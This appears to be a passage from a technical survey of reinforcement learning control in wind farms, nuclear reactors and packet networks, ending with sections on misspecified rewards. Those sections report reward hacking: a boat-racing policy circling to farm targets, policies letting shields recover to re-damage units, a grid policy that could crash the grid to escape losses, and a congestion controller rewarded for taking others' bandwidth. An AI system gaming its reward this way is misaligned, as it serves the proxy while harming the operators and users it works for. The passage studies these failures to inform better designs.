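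The reward in this study could not be used unchanged on a real farm, because it compares the farm's power with what the greedy strategy would produce in the same wind at the same moment. A simulation can run both strategies side by side, but an operator would have to estimate the greedy strategy's output.

Bizon Monroc and colleagues warn that most studies train and test a policy in the same simulator, so it is unclear whether the policy would be useful, "or even safe", on a real farm. Many studies use static simulators, which leave out the time a wake takes to travel, and policies that work in these generally fail to adapt to dynamic simulators. *WFCRL* therefore includes both kinds, so that researchers can train a policy in the static simulator and use the dynamic one as a substitute for a real farm.

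Conventional wake steering has stronger field evidence than RL. Su and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Howland and others, which reports that collective control with a predictive model increased energy production at utility scale. They describe their own wind tunnel test as the first experimental validation of offline RL for wind farms and name commercial farms as the next step.

### A salt-cooled reactor with RL at the top

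Exploration that costs a wind farm some revenue would be unacceptable in a nuclear reactor. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025) keep RL far from direct control of the equipment. Their design is for a reactor that produces 280 megawatts of thermal power at full output, with solid fuel pebbles and molten fluoride salt coolant. One pump circulates salt through the core, and another through a second loop that carries the heat away.

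| Layer | What it sets | How often |
|---|---|---|
| RL policy | Hourly power targets for the next month, and whether to stop for pump maintenance | Monthly |
| Reference governor | The power target that the plant receives | Hourly |
| Three PID loops | Control rods and the power of the two pumps | Continuously |

The RL policy has to balance meeting the grid's power requests against limiting wear on the pumps. Wear depends on the flow through a pump and on changes in that flow, so many large power changes shorten a pump's life. The policy trains on a simplified model of the plant and pumps that simulates 60 months of operation in about one second of computing time.

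The reference governor is a safety filter, a component between the policy and the equipment that changes actions predicted to break a limit. It uses a fast approximate model of the reactor to predict the effect of the requested power. The limits are at least 720 kilograms of salt per second in the first loop, at least 1,000 in the second, and at most 890 kelvin (617 °C) where the second loop leaves the heat exchanger. Lim and colleagues chose these limits to demonstrate the method.

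The PID loops then carry out the request. One moves the control rods to reach the target power, changing power by no more than 5 per cent of full power per minute. The others adjust the pumps to keep the salt at 550 °C where it enters the core and 650 °C where it leaves.

A digital twin also needs a physical plant to copy. No physical plant exists for this reactor, so the framework used a more detailed simulation, built with software from Argonne National Laboratory. It compared the approximate model with "measurements" from this simulation and adjusted some of the model's parameters to reduce the difference. All the results therefore show how well one model follows another.

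### The reactor case studies

The longest demonstration covered one year. It began with two worn pumps, and after a month the RL policy stopped the plant to service them. The plant resumed operation in March, and the reference governor held its power below the policy's targets that month and in April. In the first 24 hours, the period examined in detail, the approximate model's estimate of core power stayed within 1 per cent of the detailed simulation's. The largest errors occurred during power changes, when the pumps also wear fastest.

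The year-long run shows that the layers can work together, but it was not compared with a fixed maintenance schedule, so it can't show whether RL saved money or extended pump life.

A shorter test, with four power changes in three and a half hours, compared hourly measurements with measurements about every four minutes. The more frequent data eventually made the model more accurate during power changes, but during one of them it also caused the program to overcorrect, which made the estimate oscillate. Computing time rose only from 45 to 47 seconds.

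The most revealing case was a fault in the steam generator, which raised the temperature of the salt returning to the heat exchanger. The original framework would have missed it because it measured only core power, which the PID loops kept on target throughout the fault. The developers had to measure flow in the second loop as well and train a new approximate model on examples of this kind of temperature change. The revised framework detected the fault, but this does not show that it would detect faults the developers had not anticipated.

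Even then, the temperature exceeded its limit, first when the fault began, about halfway through the 24-hour test, before the governor had any information about it. The governor reduced the power target at hour 13, but further violations followed because it enforces limits on predicted temperatures, and the approximate model's predictions were too low. A smaller error of the same kind had caused a violation in an earlier demonstration without any fault. Lim and colleagues propose stricter limits inside the governor as a buffer, whose size would have to reflect the model's errors during faults as well as in normal operation.

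The fault also added noise to the estimates available to the RL policy, which made the primary pump appear to wear faster. A policy that relies on these estimates might schedule maintenance too early. The governor cannot correct this mistake, because an unnecessary shutdown breaks none of its limits.

### Other uses of RL in reactors

Lim and colleagues cite several narrower applications. Zhao and Smidts used RL to plan maintenance for reactor pumps whose condition operators can only partly observe. Hao and others scheduled pump maintenance in a lead-cooled reactor, with a reward for profit and limits on safety-related variables. Bae and others trained a policy to switch coolant pumps and steam generators on and off during start-up.

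Other researchers have used RL to control reactor power. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, note that several of these studies report that RL tracks power changes better than PID loops with fixed settings, often in simplified simulations. They object that RL needs a lot of trial and error, depends heavily on the choice of reward, and is hard to transfer from one reactor design to another.

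### A language model that issues rod commands

Lee and colleagues propose a learned controller that uses no RL. They started with SmolLM2-360M, a language model with 360 million parameters, and trained it to write numbers instead of sentences. Given the reactor's present power and the target power, it outputs a position, a time and a speed for each of two banks of control rods. In the paper's design, this output goes to the rods without a PID loop in between, so the model has much more authority than the RL policy for the salt-cooled reactor.

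The training examples came from KOMODO, a simulator of pressurised-water reactors. The model first learned what valid rod commands look like from examples without power values, then learned which commands produce which power change. A version that skipped the first stage succeeded in 0.3 per cent of tests.

In each test, the simulator carried out a single command and returned the final power, with no chance to correct the rods along the way. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 runs that ended within each distance of the target.

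| Controller | Within 1% | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 1,000 examples | 6.0 | 36.9 | 61.5 |
| Language model, 10,000 examples | 26.2 | 83.9 | 96.0 |
| Language model, 100,000 examples | 92.0 | 97.4 | 100 |
| Proportional rule, one setting | – | 40.7 | – |
| Proportional rule, six settings | – | 75.8 | – |
| Model trained on two starting positions, usual start | 67.3 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
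| Same model, mirrored start | 58.4 | 90.3 | 98.2 |

More training data clearly helped, but the comparison with conventional control is much weaker. Lee and colleagues label the proportional rules "PID", but these rules have no integral or derivative term and receive no feedback. The rules multiply the requested power change by a constant and move the rods once. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their baselines do not represent good current practice, and that the simulator's design ruled out continuous feedback.

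The rule with six settings failed mainly on large power reductions, where it succeeded in 16.9 per cent of runs. It relied mostly on one rod bank, which has little further effect once it is deep in the core. The language model could use both banks, so some of its advantage may come from the extra bank rather than from what it learned.

The best model missed the 5 per cent band in 53 runs. Nearly all of these failures came when it moved both rod banks at once, which succeeded in only 23 of 75 attempts. It reached the band in every medium and large power change, but in only 86 per cent of changes smaller than 10 per cent. Even that 86 per cent overstates its skill, because a controller that never moves the rods meets the criterion whenever the requested change is less than 5 per cent.

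The paper also states that the worst error was under 2 per cent, which can't be correct because 53 runs missed by more than 5 per cent and the paper puts the 99th percentile error at 7.22 per cent. The test scored only the final power, so a command that caused a large overshoot on the way could still count as a success.

All these runs started with the rods in the same position. When the researchers trained another model on two starting positions, the share of runs within 1 per cent fell to 67.3 per cent for the usual start and 58.4 per cent for the mirrored one. Errors above 10 per cent, which had disappeared from the main test, returned in about 36 of the 2,000 mirrored runs, and the largest was 21.2 per cent. Part of the difference arises because one bank in the simulated reactor has six rod assemblies and the other has four.

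The method also worked on a second simulator, PyRK, where more than 94 per cent of runs were within 1 per cent of the target. The researchers retrained the model for PyRK, so the result shows only that the training method transfers between simulators. Lee and colleagues describe the system as a possible component of a larger safety architecture. They did not test it with faulty sensors or in abnormal conditions.

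## Packet networks: sending rates and routes

Lim and colleagues added a flow measurement when their reactor framework missed a fault. A sender on the internet cannot add measurements along its path because other organisations own the links and queues, so it has to infer the state of the path from its own packets.

### What a sender observes and controls

Besides the RTT, the sender can calculate the share of packets lost and the delivery rate (the amount of data acknowledged per second). It controls only its window or its sending rate, and it has no information about how many other senders share the path or which rules they follow.

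The measurements are often ambiguous. Suppose the narrowest link carries 20 megabits per second and the RTT is 50 milliseconds when the queue is empty. A sender that transmits at 15 megabits per second measures a delivery rate of 15 megabits per second and an RTT of 50 milliseconds, and it would measure the same on a link with ten times the capacity. It finds the link's capacity only by exceeding it, when the delivery rate stops rising and the RTT starts to grow. But the RTT would also grow if another sender had just joined.

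Packet loss is also an ambiguous sign of congestion, since a weak radio signal can destroy packets on a half-empty link. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, showed the effect on a 30-megabit link that dropped 1 per cent of packets at random. Cubic slowed down after each loss and left much of the link unused, while their learned policy kept it busy. A policy can learn to distinguish the two kinds of loss because the rate of random loss stays the same when the sender speeds up, whereas loss from congestion increases.

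A policy needs earlier readings as well as the latest one to detect such patterns. Most designs divide time into short intervals, summarise the measurements in each, and give the policy several of these summaries at once. In tests by Jay and colleagues, a policy given only one interval performed worse than those given more, but a policy given two eventually performed about as well as one given ten.

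### Aurora: a policy that sets the rate alone

Jay and colleagues called their controller Aurora and presented it at a machine-learning conference in 2019. For each interval, the policy receives the slope of the latency, the ratio of the latency to the lowest seen so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. They chose slopes and ratios over absolute values so that a policy trained on one kind of link could work on another. The policy returns a number, a, and the sender changes its rate x:

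x ← x·(1 + 0.025·a) if a ≥ 0

x ← x / (1 − 0.025·a) if a < 0

When *a* is 1, a rate of 20 megabits per second rises to 20.5. If *a* is −1 in the next step, the rate returns to 20. No conventional controller runs underneath.

The reward is

r = 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent. One more packet per second is therefore worth as much as 10 milliseconds of latency or half a percentage point of loss.

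This reward gives sensible results when a sender has the link to itself. Sending faster than the link can carry only lengthens the queue, so the best rate is close to the capacity. When two senders share the link, however, either can raise its throughput by taking capacity from the other, and the reward does not count the other sender's lost throughput. On a 30-megabit link, which carries about 2,500 packets per second, taking the other sender's half adds 12,500 to the reward, enough to outweigh 12 seconds of extra latency. Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, blame this reward for Aurora's failure to share links. Jay and colleagues had already warned that a policy trained alongside TCP might learn to cause packet loss on purpose to make the TCP senders slow down.

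Aurora was trained in a simple simulator with a single sender. The simulated links carried 100 to 500 packets per second (1.2 to 6 megabits per second), with latencies of 50 to 500 milliseconds and up to 5 per cent random loss. Aurora was then tested on emulated links, where real packets pass through a real operating system and software imitates the delay and capacity of a network. It used nearly all the capacity of links from 1 to 128 megabits per second, far outside its training range. It did poorly at a latency of 1 millisecond because packet processing in the emulator added timing noise about as large as the latency itself, and the simulator had not included this noise.

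In another test, the link's capacity changed every five seconds to a random value between 16 and 32 megabits per second. Aurora nearly matched BBR's throughput with much lower latency. Compared with Copa, a hand-designed rule that responds to delay, Aurora had 4.2 per cent higher throughput and 16 per cent higher latency. These tests show that a small neural network (two layers, of 32 and 16 units) can learn to fill a link without overfilling it. They all used a single sender, so they don't show what happens when senders compete.

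### Orca: adjusting a conventional controller

Orca, which Abbasloo, Yen and Chao described in *Classic Meets Modern* (2020), lets Cubic respond to every acknowledgement and loss as usual. At longer intervals, a learned policy multiplies Cubic's window by 2^α, where α lies between −2 and 2, and Cubic continues from the new value. If the window is 100 packets, the policy can set it anywhere from 25 to 400.

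The reward builds on a measure called power, which is throughput divided by delay:

r = [(throughput − ζ·loss) / d′] ÷ [highest throughput / lowest delay]

The weight ζ sets the penalty for loss. If the actual delay is no more than β times the lowest delay seen, d′ equals that lowest delay. Otherwise, d′ equals the actual delay. This tolerance lets a short queue form without penalty, which helps keep the link busy when its capacity varies. The second bracket scales the result so that a sender that gets the highest throughput with almost no queue earns a reward of 1 on any link.

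Because Orca keeps Cubic, a tested rule adjusts the window between the policy's decisions. The policy can still quadruple the window in one step, and Liao and colleagues suggest that it may also cancel Cubic's response to loss by enlarging the window again. Senders using Cubic rely on that response to move towards equal shares of bandwidth. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, reproduced Orca's published behaviour on different hardware but dispute its developers' explanation of why it should be fair.

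Orca also inherits some of Cubic's weaknesses. In tests by Liao and colleagues, to use the link well it needed a buffer of about 0.8 times the bandwidth-delay product, which is the amount of data in transit when the link is full and the queue is empty. Their own controller, Astraea, needed a buffer of little more than 0.1 times that amount. On an emulated satellite link that lost 0.74 per cent of packets at random, Orca performed about as poorly as Cubic.

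Other hybrids give machine learning a smaller part. *CCLab* (2026), which tests learned and conventional controllers under difficult conditions, describes one called MLACC. A trained model estimates how busy the narrowest link is, and conventional rules set the sending rate. In the terms used for power plants, MLACC has a learned model rather than a learned policy like Orca's.

### Sage: learning from records of other controllers

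Sage comes from the same research group as Orca. The Sage paper, *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control* (Yen, Abbasloo and Chao, 2023), starts from the premise that each hand-designed rule does well in some conditions and badly in others. It counts how often each rule came within 10 per cent of the best result in a scenario. Vegas, which responds to delay, did so in 39 per cent of scenarios with one sender but in only 0.6 per cent of those where it shared a link with Cubic. For Cubic, the figures were 17 and 67 per cent.

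Sage uses offline RL to combine the strengths of such rules. Yen and colleagues ran 13 controllers from Linux in more than 1,000 emulated environments and recorded over 60 million data points. Each record has 69 inputs, mostly averages, minima and maxima of delay, throughput and loss over three time scales. The action is the ratio of the new window to the old one, which is a common measure for controllers that adjust their windows in quite different ways.

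The reward depends on the scenario. With one sender it is a form of power:

R₁ = (r − ξ·l)^κ / d

where r is the delivery rate, l the loss rate and d the average delay. The constant ξ sets the penalty for loss, and κ the importance of throughput relative to delay. When a Cubic sender shares the link, the reward is

R₂ = exp(−8·(x − 1)²)

where x is the delivery rate divided by a fair share of the link. An exact fair share earns 1. Half a fair share earns 0.14, and so does one and a half times a fair share, so this formula penalises a sender that takes too much as heavily as one that gets too little. Calculating x requires knowledge of the link's capacity and the number of senders. The emulator supplies both, but records from the real internet usually would not.

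Training then alternates between estimating Q-values from the records and adjusting the policy π to maximise the average of

exp(A(s, a)) · log π(a | s)

over the recorded states s and actions a. A is the advantage, the Q-value of the recorded action minus the average Q-value of the actions the policy would choose in that state. Without the first factor, the program would simply imitate the records. With it, an action whose advantage is 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as an average one, and an action whose advantage is −1 about 0.37 times. Sage can therefore behave like Vegas in one state and like Cubic in another, and outperform both over a whole connection. Like the imitation penalty in the wind farm policy of Su and colleagues, the method gives it little reason to try a window change that none of the 13 controllers made in a similar state.

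After a week of training on one graphics processor, Sage came close to the best result more often than any of the 13 controllers in the scenarios with one sender, and about as often as established TCP rules when sharing a link with Cubic. The training records came from these same environments, so the comparison doesn't test how well Sage generalises. The internet trials are better evidence. Yen and colleagues held the policy fixed and sent traffic between servers in 16 American cities and 13 locations abroad. On intercontinental paths, Sage used about 20 per cent more of the capacity than the second version of BBR, and its throughput was 1.4 times Orca's with similar delay. They repeated each test five times and caution that firm conclusions would need larger field trials.

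The controller in *Mutant* (Pappone, Sacco and Esposito) also learns from existing controllers. It uses online RL, so it adapts while handling traffic, whereas Sage's policy stays fixed.

### Astraea: fairness in the reward

Sage needs a reward for sharing because each sender otherwise scores only its own results. Liao and colleagues changed the training itself. Their controller, Astraea, learns on emulated links with two to five senders that all use the same policy and all receive the same reward:

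R = 0.1·R_thr − 0.02·R_lat − R_loss − 0.02·R_fair − 0.01·R_stab

R_thr is the total throughput of all senders divided by the link's capacity. R_lat multiplies the sending rate by the amount by which average latency exceeds a tolerated level, and is zero below that level. R_loss is the average ratio of lost to delivered data. R_stab measures how much each sender's throughput fluctuates over the last five intervals. The fairness term is

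R_fair = √[Σ(t_i − m)² / n] / Σ t_i

where t_i is the recent average throughput of sender i, m is the mean of these averages and n is the number of senders.

Astraea's reward includes a small penalty for unequal shares, which Aurora's did not. Suppose two senders fill a 100-megabit link, one at 60 megabits per second and the other at 40. R_fair is 0.1, which lowers the reward by 0.002, as much as leaving 2 per cent of the link unused. If one sender took the whole link, R_fair would be 0.5 and the penalty would be the same as for leaving 10 per cent unused. Even a small penalty can be enough to favour equal shares, because R_thr counts every sender's throughput, so a sender can't raise the reward by taking capacity from another.

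The size of the fairness penalty used in training is uncertain, though. For the 60–40 split, the paper reports a change of 0.19 in this measure, nearly double what its formula gives. It also reports that fairness hardly changed when the weight on R_fair varied between 0.05 and 0.35, a range that doesn't include the listed value of 0.02.

The program uses the capacity, the number of senders and their combined throughput only in training, to estimate Q-values. In use, each sender has only its own measurements. Liao and colleagues examined the trained policy to see how such senders could still reach equal shares. At any given throughput there is a level of delay at which the policy keeps the window constant; above it the window shrinks and below it the window grows. A sender with little throughput tolerates more delay than one with a lot. All the senders experience the same queue, so at some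 intermediate delay the fast sender slows down while the slow one speeds up, until their rates meet. (One sentence in the paper states the relation the other way round, with faster senders tolerating more delay, but that would drive the rates apart.)

Astraea changes its window by at most 2.5 per cent per interval. With the 30-millisecond intervals used in training, doubling the window takes 28 intervals, or about 0.84 seconds. When senders joined or left an emulated 100-megabit link, Astraea came within 10 per cent of the fair rate in 0.41 seconds on average, compared with 1.5 seconds for Orca. Mazilu and colleagues found that the published code configures the emulated links with fair queueing, in which the router itself divides the capacity among senders. If the original tests used that setting, fair queueing accounts for part of the result.

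The internet tests used a single sender for a minute at a time, from residential networks to Amazon's data centres. Between continents, Astraea averaged 732 megabits per second and Orca 236. Like Aurora's single-sender tests, these couldn't measure how senders share capacity, which is what sets Astraea's design apart. Han et al. (2025) argue that Astraea and similar designs don't achieve efficient fairness across varied networks.

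### The same result under different scores

The choice of reward can reverse a comparison between controllers. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, tested Sage with a score of their own, which they used to search for conditions in which it does much worse than a conventional controller:

score = 0.60 × rate + 0.25 × (base RTT / current RTT) − 0.15 × loss

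Rate is the delivery rate as a share of the path's capacity, base RTT is the round-trip time when the queue is empty, and the formula limits each term to between 0 and 1 before weighting. This is the testers' score, not the reward used to train Sage.

If no packets are lost, a controller that uses 95 per cent of the capacity but doubles the RTT scores 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.695. A controller that uses only 80 per cent but keeps the queue empty scores higher, at 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.73. Doubling the RTT from its base value lowers the score as much as leaving about 21 per cent of the link's capacity unused. Packet loss has very little effect, since losing packets equal to 1 per cent of capacity lowers the score by only 0.0015.

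The table applies three of the training rewards to the same two results. The Orca calculation assumes that a doubled delay exceeds the tolerance β. The Sage calculation uses R₁ with κ set to 2, the exponent Yen and colleagues use to rank controllers, and measures rate relative to the path's capacity and delay relative to its base RTT. Both Aurora links are within Aurora's training range.

| Score or reward | 95% of capacity, RTT doubled | 80% of capacity, empty queue |
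|---|---|---|
| Testers' score for Sage | 0.695 | **0.73** |
| Orca | 0.475 | **0.80** |
| Sage, one sender | 0.45 | **0.64** |
| Aurora, 500 packets/s, 50 ms latency | **4,650** | 3,950 |
| Aurora, 100 packets/s, 500 ms latency | −50 | **300** |

Aurora's reward is higher for the fuller link on a fast, short path and for the empty queue on a slow, long one, because it measures packets and seconds in absolute terms. The other formulas use ratios, so which option scores higher doesn't depend on the path. Under Sage's reward, the fuller link would score higher only if κ exceeded about 4.

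Hè and colleagues' score agrees with Sage's own reward in this example, but it covers only part of what Sage learned to do. They leave fairness between senders to future work, while R₂ rewards only that fairness. A sender that gives way to a Cubic sender may be doing what its training rewarded.

### Routes and traffic engineering

Routing decides which path packets take, and the people who run a network can observe much more than a sender can.

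One early learned method leaves the choice to each router. Boyan and Littman's Q-routing, from the early 1990s, gives router x an estimate Q_x(d, y) of the time a packet will need to reach destination d if it goes to neighbour y next. The observation is the destination, the action is the choice of neighbour and the cost is delivery time. After sending a packet to y, the router updates its estimate:

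Q_x(d, y) ← Q_x(d, y) + η·[q + s + min_z Q_y(d, z) − Q_x(d, y)]

where q is the time the packet waited in the queue, s is the transmission time, and the minimum is y's own best estimate for the rest of the trip. Suppose the old estimate is 30 milliseconds, the packet waited 5 and took 2 to transmit, and y's estimate is 33. The new information adds up to 40 milliseconds, so with η at 0.5 the estimate rises to 35. If another neighbour now has a lower estimate, the next packet goes there. The danger is that many routers switch to the same alternative together and overload it.

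Operators of large private networks more often set routes centrally, which they call traffic engineering. Every few minutes, a controller takes the network's layout, the capacity of each link and a table of demands, which lists how much traffic each site has for each other site. For every pair of sites it then chooses split ratios, the fraction of the traffic that each of a few permitted paths should carry. A common objective is to minimise the load on the busiest link:

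U = max over all links of (traffic on the link / capacity of the link)

Suppose 12 gigabits per second must travel between two sites, over one path with a capacity of 10 and another with a capacity of 20. An equal split loads the paths to 60 and 30 per cent, so U is 0.6. Sending 4 over the first and 8 over the second loads both to 40 per cent. If demand rises by half before the next update, the busiest link reaches 60 per cent, compared with 90 under the equal split. The objective does not include distance, so the best split would be the same if the larger path were much longer.

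When demands are known, this problem is a linear program, so standard solvers can find the exact optimum within every capacity limit without a learned policy. But on a network with thousands of sites and millions of demands, a solver may take longer than the interval between updates, and until it finishes, the routers keep using splits calculated for old traffic.

Xu, Yan and colleagues designed *Teal* (2023) to reduce that delay. A graph neural network, whose structure follows the links and paths, summarises the condition of each demand. A shared policy then chooses the splits for all demands in parallel on a graphics processor. Multi-agent RL trains this policy towards the objective for the whole network. Because the policy can assign more traffic to a link than the link can carry, a few steps of a conventional optimisation method then reduce these violations.

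Tests of *Teal* used traffic data from Microsoft's wide-area network. On a layout with more than 1,700 nodes, it came close to the optimum and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the production solver. Compared with other approximate methods of speeding up the calculation, it was 197 to 625 times faster and satisfied 6 to 32 per cent more demand. An exact solver with the same demands and objective, and enough time to finish, would do at least as well as any policy.

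The case for *Teal* therefore depends on the size of the network. If the solver takes ten seconds and updates come every five minutes, replacing it gains little, and the operator loses the exact answer and the ability to add a constraint without retraining. On a much larger network, the speed could be worth a small loss of accuracy. Unlike in a boiler, the current splits have little influence on the next table of demands, so the policy does not need to plan far ahead. RL serves mainly to train a fast approximation of the solver.

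### What runs in production

The clearest public example of a learned congestion controller on commercial hardware comes from NVIDIA, which makes network cards for data centres. Its researchers described the design in *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021). For comparison, they trained Aurora in a simulated data centre with two hosts, each sending one flow, and the flows never settled into a stable pattern. They attributed this to each sender's limited view of the network and to the other sender's changing behaviour.

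A data-centre card also has much less time to decide than an internet sender. Round trips in a data centre may take only tens of microseconds, which is too short for the card's small processor to evaluate a neural network. In *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (2022), Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues therefore trained decision trees to reproduce the neural network's outputs. A decision tree computes its output with a short series of comparisons, such as whether the RTT is above some value. Using trees cut computing time by a factor of 500. The researchers ran them on NVIDIA cards in a live cluster and report that theirs was the only method tested that did well on all their benchmarks.

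That result shows that a learned policy can control real traffic at the speed a data centre requires. However, the manufacturer ran the trial itself, and the result doesn't establish that customers use the controller in routine service. The trees only approximate the original policy, so an operator would need to test them as well as the neural network.

Internet senders have more time per decision, but processor load becomes a problem when one server handles thousands of connections. Liao and colleagues could not run 1,000 Orca flows on an 80-core machine, because Orca starts many separate copies of the program that evaluates its policy. Astraea collects requests from many senders and evaluates them together every 5 milliseconds, and with one flow it used 30 per cent less processor time than Orca. These controllers can also be hard to install. Mazilu and colleagues had to modify the Linux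 kernel, the core of the operating system, for Orca and Astraea. Sage's developers supply only a ready-built older kernel, which would not run directly on the test machine, so Mazilu and colleagues ran it in a virtual machine.

Researchers still treat routine use of these controllers as a future prospect. Mazilu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that learned congestion control was in its early days and needed substantial research before it would be ready to deploy. In 2026, Hè and colleagues motivated their work with a hypothetical operator deciding whether to replace BBR with Sage. Neither group surveyed operators, and a company can change the congestion control on its own servers without announcing it.

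The field evidence is stronger for video. Facebook researchers reported a week-long worldwide trial of an RL policy that chose what bitrate (data per second of video) to request in more than 30 million viewing sessions. They found that it outperformed the company's existing hand-designed rules. The underlying congestion control still set how fast packets were sent.

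## Objectives that leave out what operators need

A reward is misspecified when it ranks outcomes differently from the people the controller is meant to serve. Aurora's and Orca's rewards can rank the same two results in opposite order, so at least one of them is misspecified for any given operator. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes the true objective, which nobody writes down in full, from the proxy reward used in training. If the proxy ranks outcomes differently from the true objective, the controller can maximize its reward and still not produce the outcome the operator prefers.

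Almost every reward is misspecified to some degree, so a threshold for harm is useful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking, or reward exploitation, as a policy trained on the proxy doing worse than a base policy on the true objective. For a power station, the base policy would naturally be the operators' existing practice. A boiler controller that slightly undervalues the tubes would therefore be reward hacking only if it left the station worse off than that practice did, for example by ruining tubes worth more than the coal it saved.

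A controller can also fail to meet a sound objective. To tell whether the controller or the objective is at fault, engineers can recalculate the reward from measurements on the real equipment. A low reward means that the controller did badly at its own task. The salt-cooled reactor's governor, for instance, let the temperature pass its limit because its model predicted temperatures that were too low. Changing the limit would not have corrected the model. If the reward is high and the operator is still dissatisfied, the problem is probably the reward itself. Aurora, for example, receives a higher reward when it takes capacity from another sender.

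### Weights as exchange rates

DeepThermal weights efficiency at 0.8 and the reduction in nitrogen oxides at 0.2, so one unit of efficiency counts as much as four units of emission reduction. The policy's reward therefore rises with any change that adds a unit of efficiency and gives up less than four units of emission reduction.

The effect of these weights in the furnace depends on the size of the units. Suppose one unit of efficiency is four percentage points, and one unit of emission reduction is 100 milligrams per cubic metre. Half a percentage point of efficiency is then 0.125 units and counts as much as 0.5 units of emission reduction, or 50 milligrams per cubic metre. If the units are instead one percentage point and one milligram per cubic metre, the same half point counts only as much as 2 milligrams per cubic metre. The weights are the same in both cases, so an operator can't judge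 them without knowing the scaling.

Developers often scale the terms of a reward to make training work. In their wind farm benchmark, Bizon Monroc and colleagues shrink the penalty for structural loads to about the size of the reward for power. That is sensible for a benchmark, but an operator who adopted the reward unchanged would be trading fatigue against power at a rate set without considering what a blade or a megawatt-hour costs.

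A weighted sum also trades one objective against another at a fixed rate, whatever their current levels. If a permit allows 100 milligrams of nitrogen oxides, a rise from 60 to 70 may matter little to the plant, while a rise from 95 to 105 breaks the law. The reward falls by the same amount in both cases, so limits of this kind belong in a constraint.

### Limits that hold only on average

DeepThermal treats its safety limits as constraints, but training only keeps the expected total cost of violations at or below a threshold. Suppose a violation has a cost of 1 and the threshold is 0.01 per episode, where an episode is one simulated run of fixed length. A policy that breaks the limit once in every hundred episodes has an expected cost of 0.01 and satisfies the constraint. If an episode represents a day, that is three or four violations a year. A violation with ten times the cost would be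 allowed once in a thousand episodes, even if the operator could tolerate only the smaller one.

Discounting loosens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 100 steps into the episode counts 0.37 times as much as one at the start, so the same threshold would permit it in 2.7 per cent of episodes. At DeepThermal's recording interval, 100 steps take less than an hour.

Because Zhan and colleagues combine the costs of the limits into one number, the policy can also break one limit more often if it breaks another less often. Suppose furnace pressure and steam temperature have equal weights. A policy that breaks each limit in 1 per cent of episodes has the same combined cost as one that breaks the pressure limit in 2 per cent and never breaks the temperature limit. A separate threshold for each limit would prevent this, although each threshold would still hold only on average.

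Setting the threshold to zero would, in theory, forbid all violations. But a learned cost estimate will rarely be exactly zero, so the penalty weight λ would tend to keep rising during training and make the policy extremely cautious. Developers therefore have a practical reason to allow some violations, and the operator needs to know how many are allowed.

### Measurements that stand in for something else

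Some rewards omit a quantity because nobody can measure it quickly enough. Structural wear on a wind turbine builds up over years, so designers substitute something available at every step. Su and colleagues used the yaw angle. Bizon Monroc and colleagues used blade bending in one simulator. Their other simulator doesn't calculate structural loads, so there they used turbulence and differences in wind speed across the rotor.

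These substitutes can give different results. A turbine that holds a yaw angle of 10 degrees all day incurs the same angle penalty as one that keeps swinging between +10 and −10, but the second wears out its yaw drive much sooner. Puech and Read (2023), in *An Improved Yaw Control Algorithm for Wind Turbines via Reinforcement Learning*, designed a reward for a single turbine that weighs use of the yaw drive against alignment with the wind. In two simulations of 2.7 hours each, their policy produced about 0.3 per cent more net energy than the conventional controller. They value this gain at 1,500 to 2,500 euros a year for a 2-megawatt turbine, so a modest rise in repair costs that the reward left out could cancel it.

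In a packet network, a sender's own results usually serve as a proxy for the good of everyone on the path, because the sender has no access to the state of the others. Fuhrer and colleagues point out that it lacks this access even in a data centre.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found reward hacking in three simulated environments, out of four, where the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated. Operators therefore can't validate a proxy just by checking that it correlates with the real goal in past records. Training favours states with a higher proxy value, and these may lie outside the records, where the correlation may not hold. In a boiler, for example, a cooler exhaust normally goes with a well-run furnace, but if the exhaust cools too far, sulphuric acid condenses and corrodes the ducts. A reward for efficiency alone would still favour lower temperatures.

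### Reported cases of reward exploitation

There appears to be no public account of a learned controller exploiting its reward in a working power plant or packet network. The clearest cases come from games and robotics. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by learning systems. In one, a policy trained on the score of a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players but never finished the race. In another, policies rewarded for damaging enemy units let the units' shields recover so that they could damage the units again. A boiler reward that credited every fall in nitrogen oxides without penalising every rise would have the same flaw, because the policy could earn more reward by repeatedly letting emissions rise and then reducing them.

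In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, Anguiano Batanero, Fernández Pascual and Barbero Jiménez (2025) trained policies to reconnect lines, generators and loads in a small simulated grid. A full run lasts one week, or 2,016 five-minute steps, and a blackout ends it early. They warn that if most steps earn a negative reward, a policy may learn to crash the grid immediately to avoid further losses. Suppose each step loses 1 point and a blackout loses 500. Without discounting, a week of faultless operation loses 2,016 points and an immediate blackout loses about 500, so the blackout scores higher.

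They did not observe this behaviour, but designed their reward to prevent it. For a valid action, their formula simplifies to the power delivered to consumers divided by the power generated. The result is normally positive, so a blackout forfeits all the reward the policy would have earned in the rest of the week. Other designers keep the blackout penalty. According to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), many combine a large penalty with a reward for spare capacity on the lines and a bonus for completing the run. The penalty then has to be larger than any losses the policy could avoid by stopping early.

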